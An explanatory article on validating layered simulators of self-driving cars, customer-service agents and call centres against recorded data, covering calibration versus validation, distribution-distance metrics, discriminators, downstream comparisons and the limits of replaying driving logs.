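# Validating layered simulators against recorded data before deploying AI systems

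## What a layered simulator is and what validating it means

A layered simulator is a computer simulation made up of sub-models, or layers, in which the output of one layer is the input of another. Developers use such simulators to predict how an AI system will behave before they release it onto roads or let it talk to customers. The AI system is called the system under test, and the simulator is everything around it. For a self-driving car, that means the other road users, the sensors and the motion of the car; for a customer-service agent, it means the customer, the company's database and the program that marks the result. A pass in simulation is evidence about the real world only to the extent that these layers behave like the things they replace. Developers check this by comparing the layers with recorded data, such as logs of real drives or transcripts of real conversations.

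### Why developers simulate

The plainest reason to use a simulator is that road testing takes too long. Zhang's *Simulation Verification & Validation* quotes an estimate by Kalra and Paddock (2016) that automated vehicles would have to drive 11 billion miles to demonstrate that they are 20% better than human drivers. That would take 100 vehicles 500 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Serious crashes are rare, so nearly all of those miles would contain nothing of interest.

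The evidence also goes out of date when the software changes. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, notes that a change to the software can require new tests. Tests on public roads also expose other people to the failures that testers are looking for. In simulation, testers can have a child run into the road a thousand times, at slightly different speeds, on a thousand computers at once.

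Testing customer-service agents is less dangerous, but it still requires money and people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 participants to play the customers in 165 tasks. A language model can play the same customers again every time the developer changes the agent.

Live tests are still necessary. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed the known ways to reduce road testing for driver-assistance and automated driving systems. They found substantial gaps in all of them and no full replacement for field testing.

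### A driving simulator, layer by layer

A driving simulator advances in small steps of time. *DecoupleGS* (2026), which presents a simulator for systems that plan directly from camera images, gives a compact version of one step:

1. The sensor layer takes the positions of the car and of the other road users, together with a three-dimensional model of the street, and produces the images that the car's cameras would record.
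2. The system under test takes those images and a navigation command, and produces a planned path.
3. The vehicle-dynamics layer takes the planned path and the car's current motion, and produces the car's next position and speed. *DecoupleGS* uses a "kinematic bicycle model", a simplification that treats the car as one front and one rear wheel on a rigid frame and leaves out tyre slip.
4. The road-user layer takes the positions of all vehicles, including the car under test, and produces each other vehicle's next move. Here two standard traffic formulas do the work: one sets a driver's acceleration from the vehicle ahead, the other decides on lane changes.

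The new positions then go back to the sensor layer, and the loop continues until time runs out or the car crashes. The simulator outputs a driving score and the minimum time to collision, which is the closest the car came to an impact, in seconds.

A simulator can include parts of the car that one might expect to belong to the system under test. AlpaSim is an open-source driving simulator from NVIDIA. According to *PCLA-Bridge* (2026), it supplies the driving system with camera feeds and estimates of the car's own motion, but no lidar (laser range measurements), and a controller inside the simulator steers the car along the planned path. If the production car has a different controller, the difference is a simulator error, regardless of how good the driving system is. *PCLA-Bridge* also connects driving systems that output steering and pedal commands instead of a path. An adapter converts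 those commands into a short arc of waypoints, which adds another small model, with its own errors, between the driving system and the simulated road.

Layers can also change while the simulator keeps its name. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes AlpaSim as a light core that calls separate services for camera images, driving policy and physics. The paper then replaces the image service, which reconstructs recorded scenes, with a model that generates video. Evidence that the old images resembled real camera footage does not carry over to the new ones.

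### A test of a customer-service agent, layer by layer

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for customer-service agents with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both amounts.

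The simulated customer is a language model (GPT-4 in the original version). It receives this instruction, which the agent never sees, and the conversation so far, and it produces either the customer's next message or a signal that ends the conversation. Its input doesn't include the agent's interactions with the database, which a real customer on the phone wouldn't see either.

The simulated tools are ordinary program code on top of a database of users, products and orders. Each tool takes a call, such as one to return specific items from an order and refund a specific card, then changes the database accordingly and returns a result or an error message. The same call on the same database always has the same effect, whereas the simulated customer may phrase a request differently in every run.

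The agent is the system under test. It receives the customer's messages, the tools' results and a document with the company's rules, and it responds with a message to the customer or a tool call.

After the conversation ends, the grader takes the final state of the database and everything the agent told the customer, and returns a 1 or a 0. Yao and colleagues define this result as a product, *r* = *r*<sub>action</sub> × *r*<sub>output</sub>, so it is 1 only if both factors are 1. The first factor is 1 if the database matches the single correct end state (here, the water bottle returned and nothing else changed). The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information (here, the figures 54.04 and 41.64).

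Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 1 may not be sufficient for success. An agent that issues the return without asking the customer to confirm has broken the company's rules, but the grader still passes it. This is a false clearance, meaning a pass in simulation for something that would count as a failure in use. The grader runs only after the last message, so its mistakes affect the verdict but not the conversation. Mistakes by the simulated customer are more troublesome because the agent responds to them, which changes the rest of the conversation.

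This benchmark is designed so that the customer and the tools interact only through the agent. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that in the successor benchmark's telephone-support tasks, the simulated customer can also call tools, much as a real customer restarts a phone while the agent waits. The customer and tool layers can then affect each other without the system under test doing anything.

### Open and closed loops

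Both examples are closed-loop simulations, in which the system's actions change what it sees next. When the car brakes, for example, the truck ahead is farther off in the next image. In open-loop replay, the developer feeds the system a recording, which doesn't react to what the system does. The inputs are real, which is a considerable advantage for testing whether the system detects a pedestrian in a given image. But if the system would have turned left where the original driver went straight, the images still continue straight ahead. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) reviews work reporting that scores from open-loop tests of planned paths only partly track closed-loop outcomes.

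### Verification, calibration and validation

Engineers separate three activities that everyday speech tends to run together.

Verification checks whether the code does what its design prescribes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists common reasons it might not, including programming errors, unstable algorithms and numerical steps that are too coarse. In the customer-service test, verification would catch a return tool that refunds the wrong item. It needs no recordings of real customers because it compares the program only with its specification.

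Calibration adjusts the simulator's parameters until its output fits recorded data. In a driving simulator, a parameter may be tyre grip or the gap that simulated drivers keep. For a simulated customer, it may be the prompt wording that sets the customer's patience.

Validation tests whether the simulator is accurate enough for its intended use by comparing its output with recorded data that was not used to calibrate it.

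A simple braking layer shows why the two sets of data are kept apart. It has two parameters, a delay before the brakes take effect and a constant deceleration after that, and the stopping distance is speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration). Suppose the real car has a delay of 0.2 seconds and decelerates at 5 m/s². From 10 m/s (36 km/h) it stops in 2 + 10 = 12 metres. An engineer who has recordings only at that speed might settle on a delay of 0.4 seconds and a deceleration of 6.25 m/s², which also gives 4 + 8 = 12 metres, a perfect fit even though both parameters are wrong. From 30 m/s (108 km/h) the real car needs 96 metres and the simulated one 84, so the simulated car stops short of obstacles that the real one would hit.

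Comparing the layer with its calibration data again would never expose this, because the engineer chose the parameters to fit those data. *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) describes the standard remedy of building the model with one part of the data and testing it with the rest. In the braking example, even that would fail if the engineer split the recordings at random, because the held-back stops would also start from 10 m/s. The validation data must be new and must also cover the conditions in which the simulator will be used. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) makes the general point that agreement with observations shows only that a model can predict those quantities under those conditions, and that any prediction beyond them is an extrapolation that needs its own argument. The paper adds that calibration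 doesn't guarantee a good fit even to the calibration data, because it finds only the best fit the model allows. If that fit is poor, the fault probably lies in the form of the model rather than in its parameter values.

### Valid for a stated purpose

In his work on simulation methodology, Sargent holds that a model is valid only for a particular purpose, and that a model used to answer several questions needs a separate check for each. It may be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another. If it fails a single check within its intended range of use, it is invalid for that use. Passing many checks does not establish that it is valid under untested conditions.

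A simulator can be accurate enough to rank two systems but not to estimate their failure rates. Suppose agent A resolves 70% of real customers' requests and agent B resolves 60%. The simulated customers are clearer and more patient than real ones, which raises both scores by 12 points, to 82% and 72%. The direction of this error is realistic, since Zhou and colleagues found that agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with human ones. A company using these scores would correctly pick agent A, but it would expect 18% of A's calls to need a human employee when the true figure is 30%. The ranking stayed correct because the error helped both agents equally. If patient customers had added 25 points to B's score, B would have come out ahead.

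Lambertenghi and colleagues extend the list of purposes to four: finding failures, comparing versions, deciding pass or fail, and estimating risk in operation. Each requires different evidence, and different flaws matter for each. Better images may leave a car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a fail if the car was already braking at the last moment.

A realistic appearance is therefore a poor guide to validity. Oefinger and colleagues compared two "world models", a newer type of driving simulator that learns from recordings to generate video of what happens next. The model with the better images was worse at making the scene respond to the car's actions, and closed-loop tests depend on that response. Conversely, an inaccurate model can still be useful. Oliver and colleagues observe that engineers routinely rely on Newtonian mechanics, which is false in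 the strict scientific sense, because its errors do not affect the predictions they need.

Sargent recommends setting the required accuracy before development starts, or very early in it. A team that sets the tolerance after seeing the mismatch between simulator and data can always choose one that its simulator meets. Sargent also distinguishes the builder's risk of rejecting a valid model, which mostly wastes effort, from the user's risk of accepting an invalid one, which he wants kept small.

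### Three questions for a validation

Validating a layered simulator includes checking each layer against recorded data. Zhang divides the moving parts of a driving simulator into traffic, vehicle, system and sensor levels and suggests comparing them with recordings in different ways, such as by image realism for sensors and by vehicle paths for traffic. Each comparison needs a measure of how far the simulated data are from the recorded data. Oliver and colleagues place single-layer tests at the base of a "validation pyramid", where experiments are cheapest, numerous and well controlled. Experiments nearer the top involve more layers at once, cost more and produce noisier data.

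The assembled simulator needs to be compared with real runs even when each layer is accurate, because errors can pass from one layer to the next and grow. An accurate camera model is little help if the simulated drivers around the car don't behave like real ones. Only runs of the whole system can reveal an effect nobody thought to model. Established practice is weakest for this part of validation. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) reviews five frameworks for judging simulation models and finds that all five address individual models. How to extend them to an assembled simulator is unresolved, and recordings of the complete system are often missing, particularly early in a design or when a supplier cannot share its test data.

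A measured mismatch between simulation and reality matters to a decision if it changes what the system under test does, and that change alters the verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues ask for evidence on both links, but there is little in the literature. Of the 235 studies they reviewed, 61 measured the gap between simulation and reality in more than one of four respects (sensor data, behaviour of the driving system, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes), and three covered all four. Even a study that measures all four may not have traced whether an error in the sensor data changed the safety outcome.

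## Checking each layer against its own recordings

To check one layer, engineers take it out of the simulator and feed it recorded inputs instead of the output of the layer before it. They then compare its output with what the real component produced from the same inputs. Recorded inputs keep the errors of other layers out of the comparison. If a radar model received its traffic from a simulated road, an error in either could cause a wrong radar reading.

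### The procedure for one layer

*Deep Evaluation Metric* (Ngo, Bauer and Resch, 2021) applied this procedure to a car radar. The team drove a target car around an empty test site in front of the radar, while satellite positioning and motion sensors recorded the cars' positions, headings and speeds. They used these records as inputs, replaying them in a virtual copy of the site where a radar model produced simulated detections (the points at which a radar registers a reflection). They then compared these with the real radar's detections from the same drive. Because the radar model has a random component, they simulated the drive 100 times and averaged the results.

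The recordings must be separate from the calibration data, which is difficult when each experiment is large and expensive, as *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation* (2007) acknowledges. They should also test the layer under the conditions that matter for the decision. *Optimal Design of Validation Experiments for the Prediction of Quantities of Interest* (2023) summarises earlier guidelines that validation experiments should be sensitive to any parameter or modelling error that the final prediction is sensitive to. For an emergency-braking system, ten close approaches may reveal much more about the radar model's accuracy than an hour of following a car at 80 metres.

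Engineers should set the acceptance limit before they see the comparison, but choosing it is hard. Oliver and colleagues point out that the most relevant figure would be the error that the mismatch causes in the final prediction. That error is usually unknown, so the limit is generally a matter of expert opinion. They propose asking whether the recorded value is a plausible outcome of the model, given all its stated uncertainties, and rejecting the model if the value is too improbable, for example at a threshold of 5% or 1%. Overstating the uncertainties weakens this test, because very wide error bars make almost any recording plausible.

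An ordinary significance test is a poor substitute for a limit, because its result depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the mismatch. Brown, Gans and colleagues (2005), in *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center*, tested whether calls to a bank arrived at random, at a rate that stayed constant for six minutes at a time. Their test measures the deviation from this pattern on a scale from 0 to 1. In a sample of 420 calls, the deviation was 0.032, and the test did not reject the pattern (p ≈ 0.8). In a sample of about 48,000 calls, the deviation was only 0.009, but the test rejected the pattern (p ≈ 0.00007). A limit in metres, seconds or missed detections doesn't have this problem, but it requires a measure of mismatch in those units.

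### The area between two curves

Many layers are random, so engineers can't expect each simulated reading to equal its recorded counterpart. They compare distributions instead. A cumulative distribution curve gives, for every value *x*, the share of readings at or below *x*. If *F* is the curve for the recorded readings and *G* the curve for the simulated ones, the area between them is

*A* = ∫ |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)| d*x*.

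Engineers call this the area validation metric. It is a special case of the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance (*Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, 2013). If the two distributions are thought of as piles of earth, the distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it moves.

For two samples of the same size, the calculation needs no integral. One sorts both samples, pairs the smallest with the smallest and so on, and averages the differences. Suppose a radar measures the distance to a parked car five times, and the radar model simulates the same five measurements (all figures in metres):

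| Rank | Recorded | Simulated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.6 | 20.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 19.9 | 20.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 20.9 | 20.2 | 0.7 |

The differences add up to 1.4, so the area is 1.4 / 5 = 0.28 metres. Both samples have a mean of 20.1 metres, so comparing the means would have revealed no fault. The area is above zero because the simulated radar is too consistent. It never produces a reading almost a metre off, as the real radar occasionally does, and those may be the readings that the braking system mishandles.

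For the same reason, *Probabilistic Repair Logistics Modeling for Utility-Scale PV Inverter Fleets Using Event-Driven Simulation* (2026) uses this measure for the repair times of solar-power equipment. Some units go to scrap after a quick check and others pass through several rounds of repair, so the durations form two clusters and a mean describes neither. The paper compares 43 recorded durations with 43 simulated ones, and the result is an average error in days, which a maintenance planner can judge directly.

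However, the area alone doesn't show what is wrong with the model. If the radar model had reproduced the real scatter perfectly but added 0.28 metres to every reading, the area would also be 0.28. An engineer could correct that fault by subtracting a constant, whereas the overly consistent radar needs a different noise model. *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (2024) distinguishes these faults by splitting the area into a part due to a shift and a part due to a difference in spread.

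With few recorded readings, the area can also favour the wrong simulator. *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* reports that the area reliably favours the true distribution only as the number of observations grows without limit. With a single reading, for example, a simulator that always outputs the middle value will, on average, land closer to that reading than one that reproduces the real scatter. The five readings in the table illustrate the calculation but are too few to validate a radar.

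Often each speed or distance has only one recorded reading. *Quantitative model validation techniques* (2012) describes how to pool these readings. For each one, the engineer calculates the share of simulated readings under the same conditions that fall below it. If the simulator is right, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the simulated values are consistently too high, the shares cluster below 0.5, and the area between their cumulative curve and that of an even spread becomes large. The method requires a simulator with some randomness, since a single fixed output provides no distribution to compare with the recording.

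### Outputs with more than one dimension

A radar detection has both a position and a speed, so detections can't be sorted along a single line. Computing the area separately for each quantity can miss faults in how the quantities vary together. Suppose half of the real drivers on a road are slow and keep short gaps, while the other half are fast and keep long gaps. In the simulator, the slow drivers keep the long gaps and the fast drivers keep the short ones. The distributions of speeds and gaps both match the real ones perfectly, but the simulated road is far more dangerous.

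Maximum mean discrepancy compares the quantities jointly. It needs a similarity score *k* that is 1 for two identical data points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A common choice is *k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2*σ*²), where *σ* sets how far apart two points must be to count as different. With *x* and *x*′ drawn from the recorded data and *y* and *y*′ from the simulated data, the squared discrepancy is

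MMD² = mean *k*(*x*, *x*′) + mean *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × mean *k*(*x*, *y*).

If the simulated points resemble the recorded ones as much as the points in each set resemble each other, the terms cancel. In the driver example, if *σ* is so small that only drivers of the same type count as similar, two random real drivers match half the time, as do two random simulated drivers, but a real and a simulated driver never match. The result is ½ + ½ − 0 = 1, a large mismatch. Comparing speed alone would give ½ + ½ − 2 × ½ = 0.

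The choice of *σ* affects the verdict, so it should be settled in advance. The result also has no physical unit, which makes a limit harder to justify than one in metres. The Wasserstein distance also extends to several dimensions, but computing it then requires a search for the way of moving the points that involves the least total movement. *Probabilistic Model Validation for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2014) considers both measures and argues for the Wasserstein distance.

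### Training a program to spot the simulation

With either measure, someone has to decide which features of the data to compare. A discriminator leaves that to a learning program. Engineers label recorded data "real" and simulator output "simulated", train a classifier on part of the collection and test it on the rest. If *p* and *q* are the probability densities of real and simulated data, and the test contains equal numbers of both, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of

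½ + ¼ ∫ |*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)| d*x*,

which is 50% if the two distributions are identical and 100% if they don't overlap. An actual classifier usually does worse than the best possible one. High accuracy therefore proves that there is a difference, but accuracy near 50% may only mean that the classifier was weak or had too little data.

In *Deep Evaluation Metric*, Ngo and colleagues trained a neural network to distinguish real radar data from a radar model's simulated data, using about 3 million detections from 235 driving scenarios. It classified 82% of the test data correctly. On a separate drive that they had kept out of both training and testing, in which the target car drove a figure of eight, it recognised 92% of the real data and 89% of the simulated data, so the model's output was still easy to distinguish from real radar data.

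They also used the network's confidence that each moment of data was real as a measure of realism, and compared it with two conventional distance measures. The radar model had a known fault at close range. It simulated reflections only from the car's outer shell, so the many nearby detections formed an L along two sides, whereas a real radar also detects points inside the outline. The network's confidence fell on both close passes. The Wasserstein distance did not worsen on either, and the average distance to the nearest point changed sharply only when the car was directly in front of the sensor.

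All three measures also failed to detect a second fault, which was that the model produced too few detections at long range. Ngo and colleagues suspect that the distant point clouds were too sparse for the network to evaluate. The Wasserstein distance can miss this fault because it divides by the total amount moved, so a cloud with half the points in the same arrangement can score almost perfectly. The team knew of both faults only because they had looked at the point clouds, and they judged the measures against that visual inspection.

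A discriminator can also pick up differences that don't matter. The call-centre records that Brown and colleagues used give times to the nearest second, so a discriminator could identify simulated calls by their fractions of a second alone. Engineers need to find out which differences the discriminator relied on before they draw conclusions from a high accuracy. The same applies to text, such as the replies of a simulated tool to a language-model agent.

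### Comparing the data or what a program makes of it

One way to find out whether a difference between simulated and recorded data matters is to run the next program in the chain on both. For a radar, that program is the tracker, which groups detections into objects and follows them over time. This downstream comparison tests whether the tracker reports the same cars in the same places, whereas a direct comparison tests whether the simulated detections resemble the real ones.

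Ngo, Bauer and Resch (2021) did both for three radar models in *A Multi-Layered Approach for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Radar Perception*. The ideal model detects every car within range and places points along its outline without measurement errors. The data-driven model draws its detections from patterns learned from real radar measurements. The ray-tracing model follows simulated radio beams to the objects they hit and adds noise and a detection threshold. The table gives the results for the figure-of-eight drive, scaled from 0 to 1. Lower is better except for box overlap, which measures how much the tracker's estimated outlines from simulated and real data overlap.

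| Measure | Ideal | Data-driven | Ray tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Direct* | | | |
| Distance to nearest point | 0.381 | 0.051 | 0.152 |
| Wasserstein distance, whole cloud | 0.398 | 0.055 | 0.173 |
| Error in number of points | 0.435 | 0.304 | 0.064 |
| Wasserstein distance, range | 0.260 | 0.341 | 0.331 |
| Wasserstein distance, angle | 0.089 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Wasserstein distance, speed | 0.409 | 0.040 | 0.161 |
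| *Downstream* | | | |
| Combined tracking error | 0.342 | 0.314 | 0.304 |
| Box overlap (higher is better) | 0.545 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| Position error, lengthwise | 0.292 | 0.287 | 0.231 |
| Position error, sideways | 0.243 | 0.258 | 0.189 |
| Error in number of objects | 0.093 | 0.000 | 0.004 |

The two comparisons ranked the models differently. The ideal model had by far the best box overlap, although its point clouds were the least realistic on four of the six direct measures. Ngo and colleagues conclude that it gave the more realistic tracking result in this drive, but their figures support that only for the boxes, since it came last on three of the other four tracking measures. Of the other two models, the data-driven model produced point clouds about three times closer to the real ones than the ray-tracing model did, yet the tracker's position errors were smaller with ray tracing.

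A developer needs both comparisons. The downstream result is closer to what the developer cares about, but it holds only for that tracker and that drive, and a new version of the tracker might react to details that the old one smoothed out. It can also make a sensor model with too few errors look good. The ideal radar never misses a car within range, so a developer who chose it for its boxes could not use it to test what the tracker does after a missed detection.

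Ngo and colleagues average four groups of measures, weighted equally, into one gap. For the table, this average is roughly 0.32 for the ideal model and 0.23 to 0.24 for the other two, which hides the disagreement. They acknowledge that some uses may call for different weights. The ray-tracing model had the smallest gap in almost all of the eight scenario types. The exception was several cars crossing in front of the radar, where the data-driven model did best. Gaps were larger with several vehicles than with one, probably because the models leave out signals that bounce off more than one surface.

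### The validation pyramid

The validation pyramid has single-layer tests at its base and tests of many layers near its top. An experiment's place in the pyramid also determines what the experiment is good for. Oliver and colleagues recommend calibrating with experiments at the base, because the data there are plentiful and clean and a misfit can have only one cause. Experiments near the top mix the errors of several layers, so they are a poor basis for adjusting any single parameter, but engineers need them for validation.

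*Optimal Data Split Methodology for Model Validation* (2011) argues that the rule has limits because all the available experiments are often equally informative about the final prediction. The pyramid then doesn't determine which ones to use for calibration. The paper proposes considering every possible division of the data into calibration and validation sets of a chosen size.

Oliver and colleagues also require each layer to stay within the range in which engineers have calibrated and tested it. The assembled simulator can still go beyond anything on record, because each layer has its own range. A tyre model tested on wet roads and a radar model tested on lorries could together simulate a lorry braking in the rain, even if nobody ever recorded one. This argument relies on a trustworthy theory connecting the layers. In their examples that theory is physics, such as the conservation of energy,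 but no comparable theory connects a simulated customer to a simulated database.

Mavromatis, Tassi and colleagues (2017), in *Agile Calibration Process of Full-Stack Simulation Frameworks for V2X Communications*, worked up such a pyramid with a simulator of radio messages between cars and roadside units. They began with two devices about 6.5 metres apart in a chamber that absorbs radio echoes, then moved to an urban, a suburban and a rural road. In the chamber, the simulated data rate was within about 1 megabit per second of the measured one. But they multiplied the simulated jitter (the variation in the time between messages) by 56,000 to bring it to the right order of magnitude. They attribute the difference to the real devices' single-core processors, which couldn't feed data to the radio at a steady rate. The simulator had no layer for the processor, and multiplying the jitter by a number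 fitted in one chamber doesn't add that layer.

On the roads, new errors appeared at long range. At 200 metres on the suburban road, the weaker of two transmitters delivered no data in its two fastest modes, while the simulator predicted about 3 and 1.2 megabits per second. Mavromatis and colleagues advise comparing trends instead of absolute values. Trends may be enough to choose between transmission modes, but absolute delay matters for a collision warning because it has to arrive in time.

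### A call centre tested on later months and at a second bank

Radar engineers can repeat a drive on a test site, but for layers that stand in for people, the records are usually whatever an organisation happened to keep. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) builds a simulated call centre from such records to test whether language models can manage one. The language model under test reads a fictional bank's management reports, chooses a plan and forecasts the effects of changes such as extra evening staff or an AI voice agent. The simulator consists of the callers, the staff and the queue between them.

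Siddiqui and Perera fitted the simulator to records from January to June 1999 at Bank A, the Israeli bank whose calls Brown and colleagues had studied. For each type of call, they estimated how many arrive in each hour of each weekday, how long staff spend on them, how long callers wait before hanging up, and how often people call again within 24 hours. A caller who gets an answer after two minutes might have waited for ten, so they estimated patience with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard statistical method that treats such a wait as a lower bound on the caller's patience.

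For the first test, they had set aside Bank A's records from July to December 1999. For the second, they used 2001 to 2003 records from the consumer-loan line of Bank B, a US bank. In both tests, they gave the simulator the recorded call arrival times and number of staff on duty, then simulated how long callers waited and whether they hung up. They set the criteria before each test and report that the simulator reproduced the aggregate outcomes at both banks.

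In the records, the way the centre assigned calls to staff and the level of service callers received both changed over time. Siddiqui and Perera therefore draw each from a range when they generate the fictional banks.

The paper doesn't state the criteria or the size of the errors, so readers can't tell whether the simulator matched the records closely or the test was lenient. The call records are available from a university archive, but the simulation engine is private, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. The tests took arrival times from the records, so they didn't check the layer that generates arrivals. Brown and colleagues' study gives that layer some support, but for regular calls they tested six-minute blocks, while the simulator estimates its rates by the hour.

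A test on later months shows whether patterns from the first half of the year persist or whether the simulator might only be reproducing peculiarities of the months used to fit it. At Bank A the test was harder because the call centre itself changed. Brown and colleagues report that customers with internet questions got a separate group of agents from August, and that some agents had been hanging up on callers to get extra rest until the bank took steps against it in October. Calls shorter than ten seconds made up 7% of the total from January to October and 2% afterwards. The fitting months therefore contained many more of these hang-ups than the last two test months. A simulator could match the average wait over the whole test period and still be wrong for November. Siddiqui and Perera's account of the test doesn't mention the hang-ups.

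Later months at the same bank involve the same customers and services and most of the same habits. A second bank has different ones, so a match there is evidence that the queue model is sound and not just tuned to one office. Siddiqui and Perera do not report whether they estimated patience and handling times afresh from Bank B's records or kept Bank A's numbers. A match supports the model's structure in either case, but it is evidence that Bank A's numbers apply elsewhere only if the researchers kept them.

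Neither test covers changes that the banks never made. Adding staff only alters how the centre serves existing calls, so its effect follows from the validated queue. But the records contain no AI voice agent, so Siddiqui and Perera had to assume what one would do. For example, they assume that it resolves between 14% and 36% of calls, a range based on a customer survey by the research firm Gartner. In one of their main results, the language models forecast that a voice agent would raise repeat calls by 0.46 to 0.58 percentage points, against 0.10 in the simulator, and the paper concludes that the models overestimated the effect about fivefold. However, the 0.10 follows from the simulator's assumptions about voice agents, which nobody has compared with recordings of one, so the error could also be in the simulator.

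## Replaying driving logs and the point where a replay stops being valid

The bank records could not show how callers would respond to a voice agent the banks had never had. Developers of self-driving cars face the same problem with every software update, because their logs show how other road users behaved around the old software.

### From a recorded drive to a replay

A driving log contains the raw sensor data and the car's own motion. Open-loop replay of the log is enough to test perception software. Engineers compare the objects the software detects with hand-labelled objects. The recorded rain, glare and dirt on the lens are real, so there is no sensor model to validate.

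Planning software needs a closed loop because its decisions move the car. Applied Intuition's *Using Re-Simulation to Verify an AV Stack Against Disengagements* (2021), a post by a maker of driving simulators, describes how this works:

1. Engineers run the recorded sensor data through the perception software and keep the list of detected road users.
2. They put a simulated car where the recorded car started and let the planning software drive it.
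3. The simulator moves the other road users along their recorded paths.
4. The log may give their positions relative to the recorded car, so the simulator recalculates them relative to the simulated one.
5. A set of rules decides whether the run passes.

In the post's example, a car approaches the end of a traffic jam and the safety driver brakes. Open-loop replay shows what the perception software detected, but not whether the car would have stopped by itself. In re-simulation, the software keeps driving and the car hits the stationary traffic, so the driver was right to step in.

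Applied Intuition recommends checking the set-up by re-simulating stretches in which the safety driver did not intervene and confirming that the simulated car stays close to the recorded one. But a close match on these stretches can't validate the runs that engineers care about most, in which the new software does something different. The company also warns that software running on a slow cloud computer may react late.

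### Six metres behind the recording

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert et al., 2023) uses the term "pose divergence" for the resulting difference between the car's behaviour in the log and in the simulation, for example in position, heading or speed.

Suppose the recorded car drove at a steady 15 m/s (54 km/h) and the new software brakes at 3 m/s² for two seconds. The recorded car covers 30 metres in that time. The simulated car covers 15 × 2 − ½ × 3 × 2² = 24 metres, so it is 6 metres behind the recorded position and has slowed to 9 m/s. If another car was following 20 metres behind, the gap is now 14 metres. The follower continues at 15 m/s because the car in front of it did not slow down in the recording. If the simulated car stays at 9 m/s, the follower hits it 2.3 seconds later.

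A real driver would have seen the brake lights. If that driver had braked just as hard one second later, both cars would have ended up at 9 m/s with 14 metres between them. The collision in the replay is therefore not evidence about the new software. Montali and colleagues observe that replayed road users seem much more aggressive than real ones because they never deviate from their path.

A replay can also hide a real failure. For example, a pedestrian may have waited at the kerb because the recorded car was approaching fast. If the new software slows down, a real pedestrian might take that as an invitation to cross, but the recorded one stays at the kerb. The run passes, and engineers are less likely to review a pass than a crash. Replays of logged conversations have the same weakness once a new chat model answers differently from the old one.

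The simplest remedy is to use only a short window of the replay. *Collision Evaluation for Log-Based Simulations* (Nygaard, McCarthy and Stout, 2022), a Waymo patent, states that a replay may be realistic only until the car first behaves differently from the log. How long the replay remains usable after that depends on who is nearby. In the braking example, the follower could hardly have reacted within the first second, when the simulated car falls 1.5 metres behind. On an empty road, the replay would remain usable for longer.

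A short window also limits how far errors can grow, but it may end before the outcome is known. If the replay stops while the car is still braking, engineers have to judge the run by a substitute such as the time to collision. They need evidence that the substitute predicts actual crashes.

### What the car would have seen from its new position

If the simulated car is six metres behind its recorded position, its cameras should see different images from those in the log. Simulators such as AlpaSim can reconstruct the recorded scene in three dimensions and render it from the new position, but the renderer is then another layer to validate. Engineers need to compare its output with real images from positions that the reconstruction did not use, for instance from a second drive in the next lane, and measure how quickly the discrepancy grows with distance from the recorded path. They cannot use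 the log to validate parts of the scene that the cameras never recorded, such as the far side of a parked lorry.

It takes less work to skip the images and give the planner the recalculated list of road users, as in step 4 above. The list then needs validating, because it still contains the detection errors made from the old position. If engineers clean up those errors, they create a different problem, which Wagner, Groh and colleagues encountered at the Technical University of Munich and BMW and described in *Towards Cross-Verification and Use of Simulation in the Assessment of Automated Driving* (2019).

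They recorded a test drive in which a prototype drove itself at 100 km/h and another car cut in from the left and braked. A satellite reference system measured positions to within a centimetre, alongside the prototype's own radar, lidar and cameras. This gave them two versions of the drive, the true one and the one measured by the prototype's sensors. They fitted smooth speed and heading curves to the positions in each version, then re-simulated both. In the simulations, the other car followed its curves, while the prototype ran the same driving software as in the real test and could respond. They then fitted curves to the simulated drives and calculated the accident risk over time.

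By comparing the vehicle paths before and after every step, they could attribute the error to its sources:

| Source of error | True version | Sensor version |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | None | Other car appears about 1.4 m too far away; its speed and heading arrive late |
| Fitting curves to the recording | Negligible | Significant, because it removes the delay |
| Re-simulation | Largest error | Smaller than in the true version |
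| Fitting curves to the result | Negligible | Negligible |

The re-simulation error was large because the software behaved differently than it had on the road, where the prototype only braked. In both re-simulations, the prototype began to change lanes to the left, and with the true version it reacted about a second earlier than on the road.

The 1.4-metre offset made the other car appear closer in the true version than in the sensor data. Wagner and colleagues conclude that this explains only a small part of the change, because the prototype covers 1.4 metres in 0.05 seconds at 100 km/h. That calculation uses the prototype's own speed, although the gap between two cars closes at the difference between their speeds. The two re-simulations are better evidence for the conclusion, because only one of them contained the offset and their reaction times differed by about 0.05 seconds.

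Wagner and colleagues therefore blame the delay in the sensor data. The prototype's sensors estimated speed mostly from changes in position, so on the road it detected the other car's braking late. Fitting consistent curves removed this delay from the sensor version too. With the cleaner data, the software could detect the braking earlier than it had on the road, and the estimated accident risk fell by more than a factor of ten.

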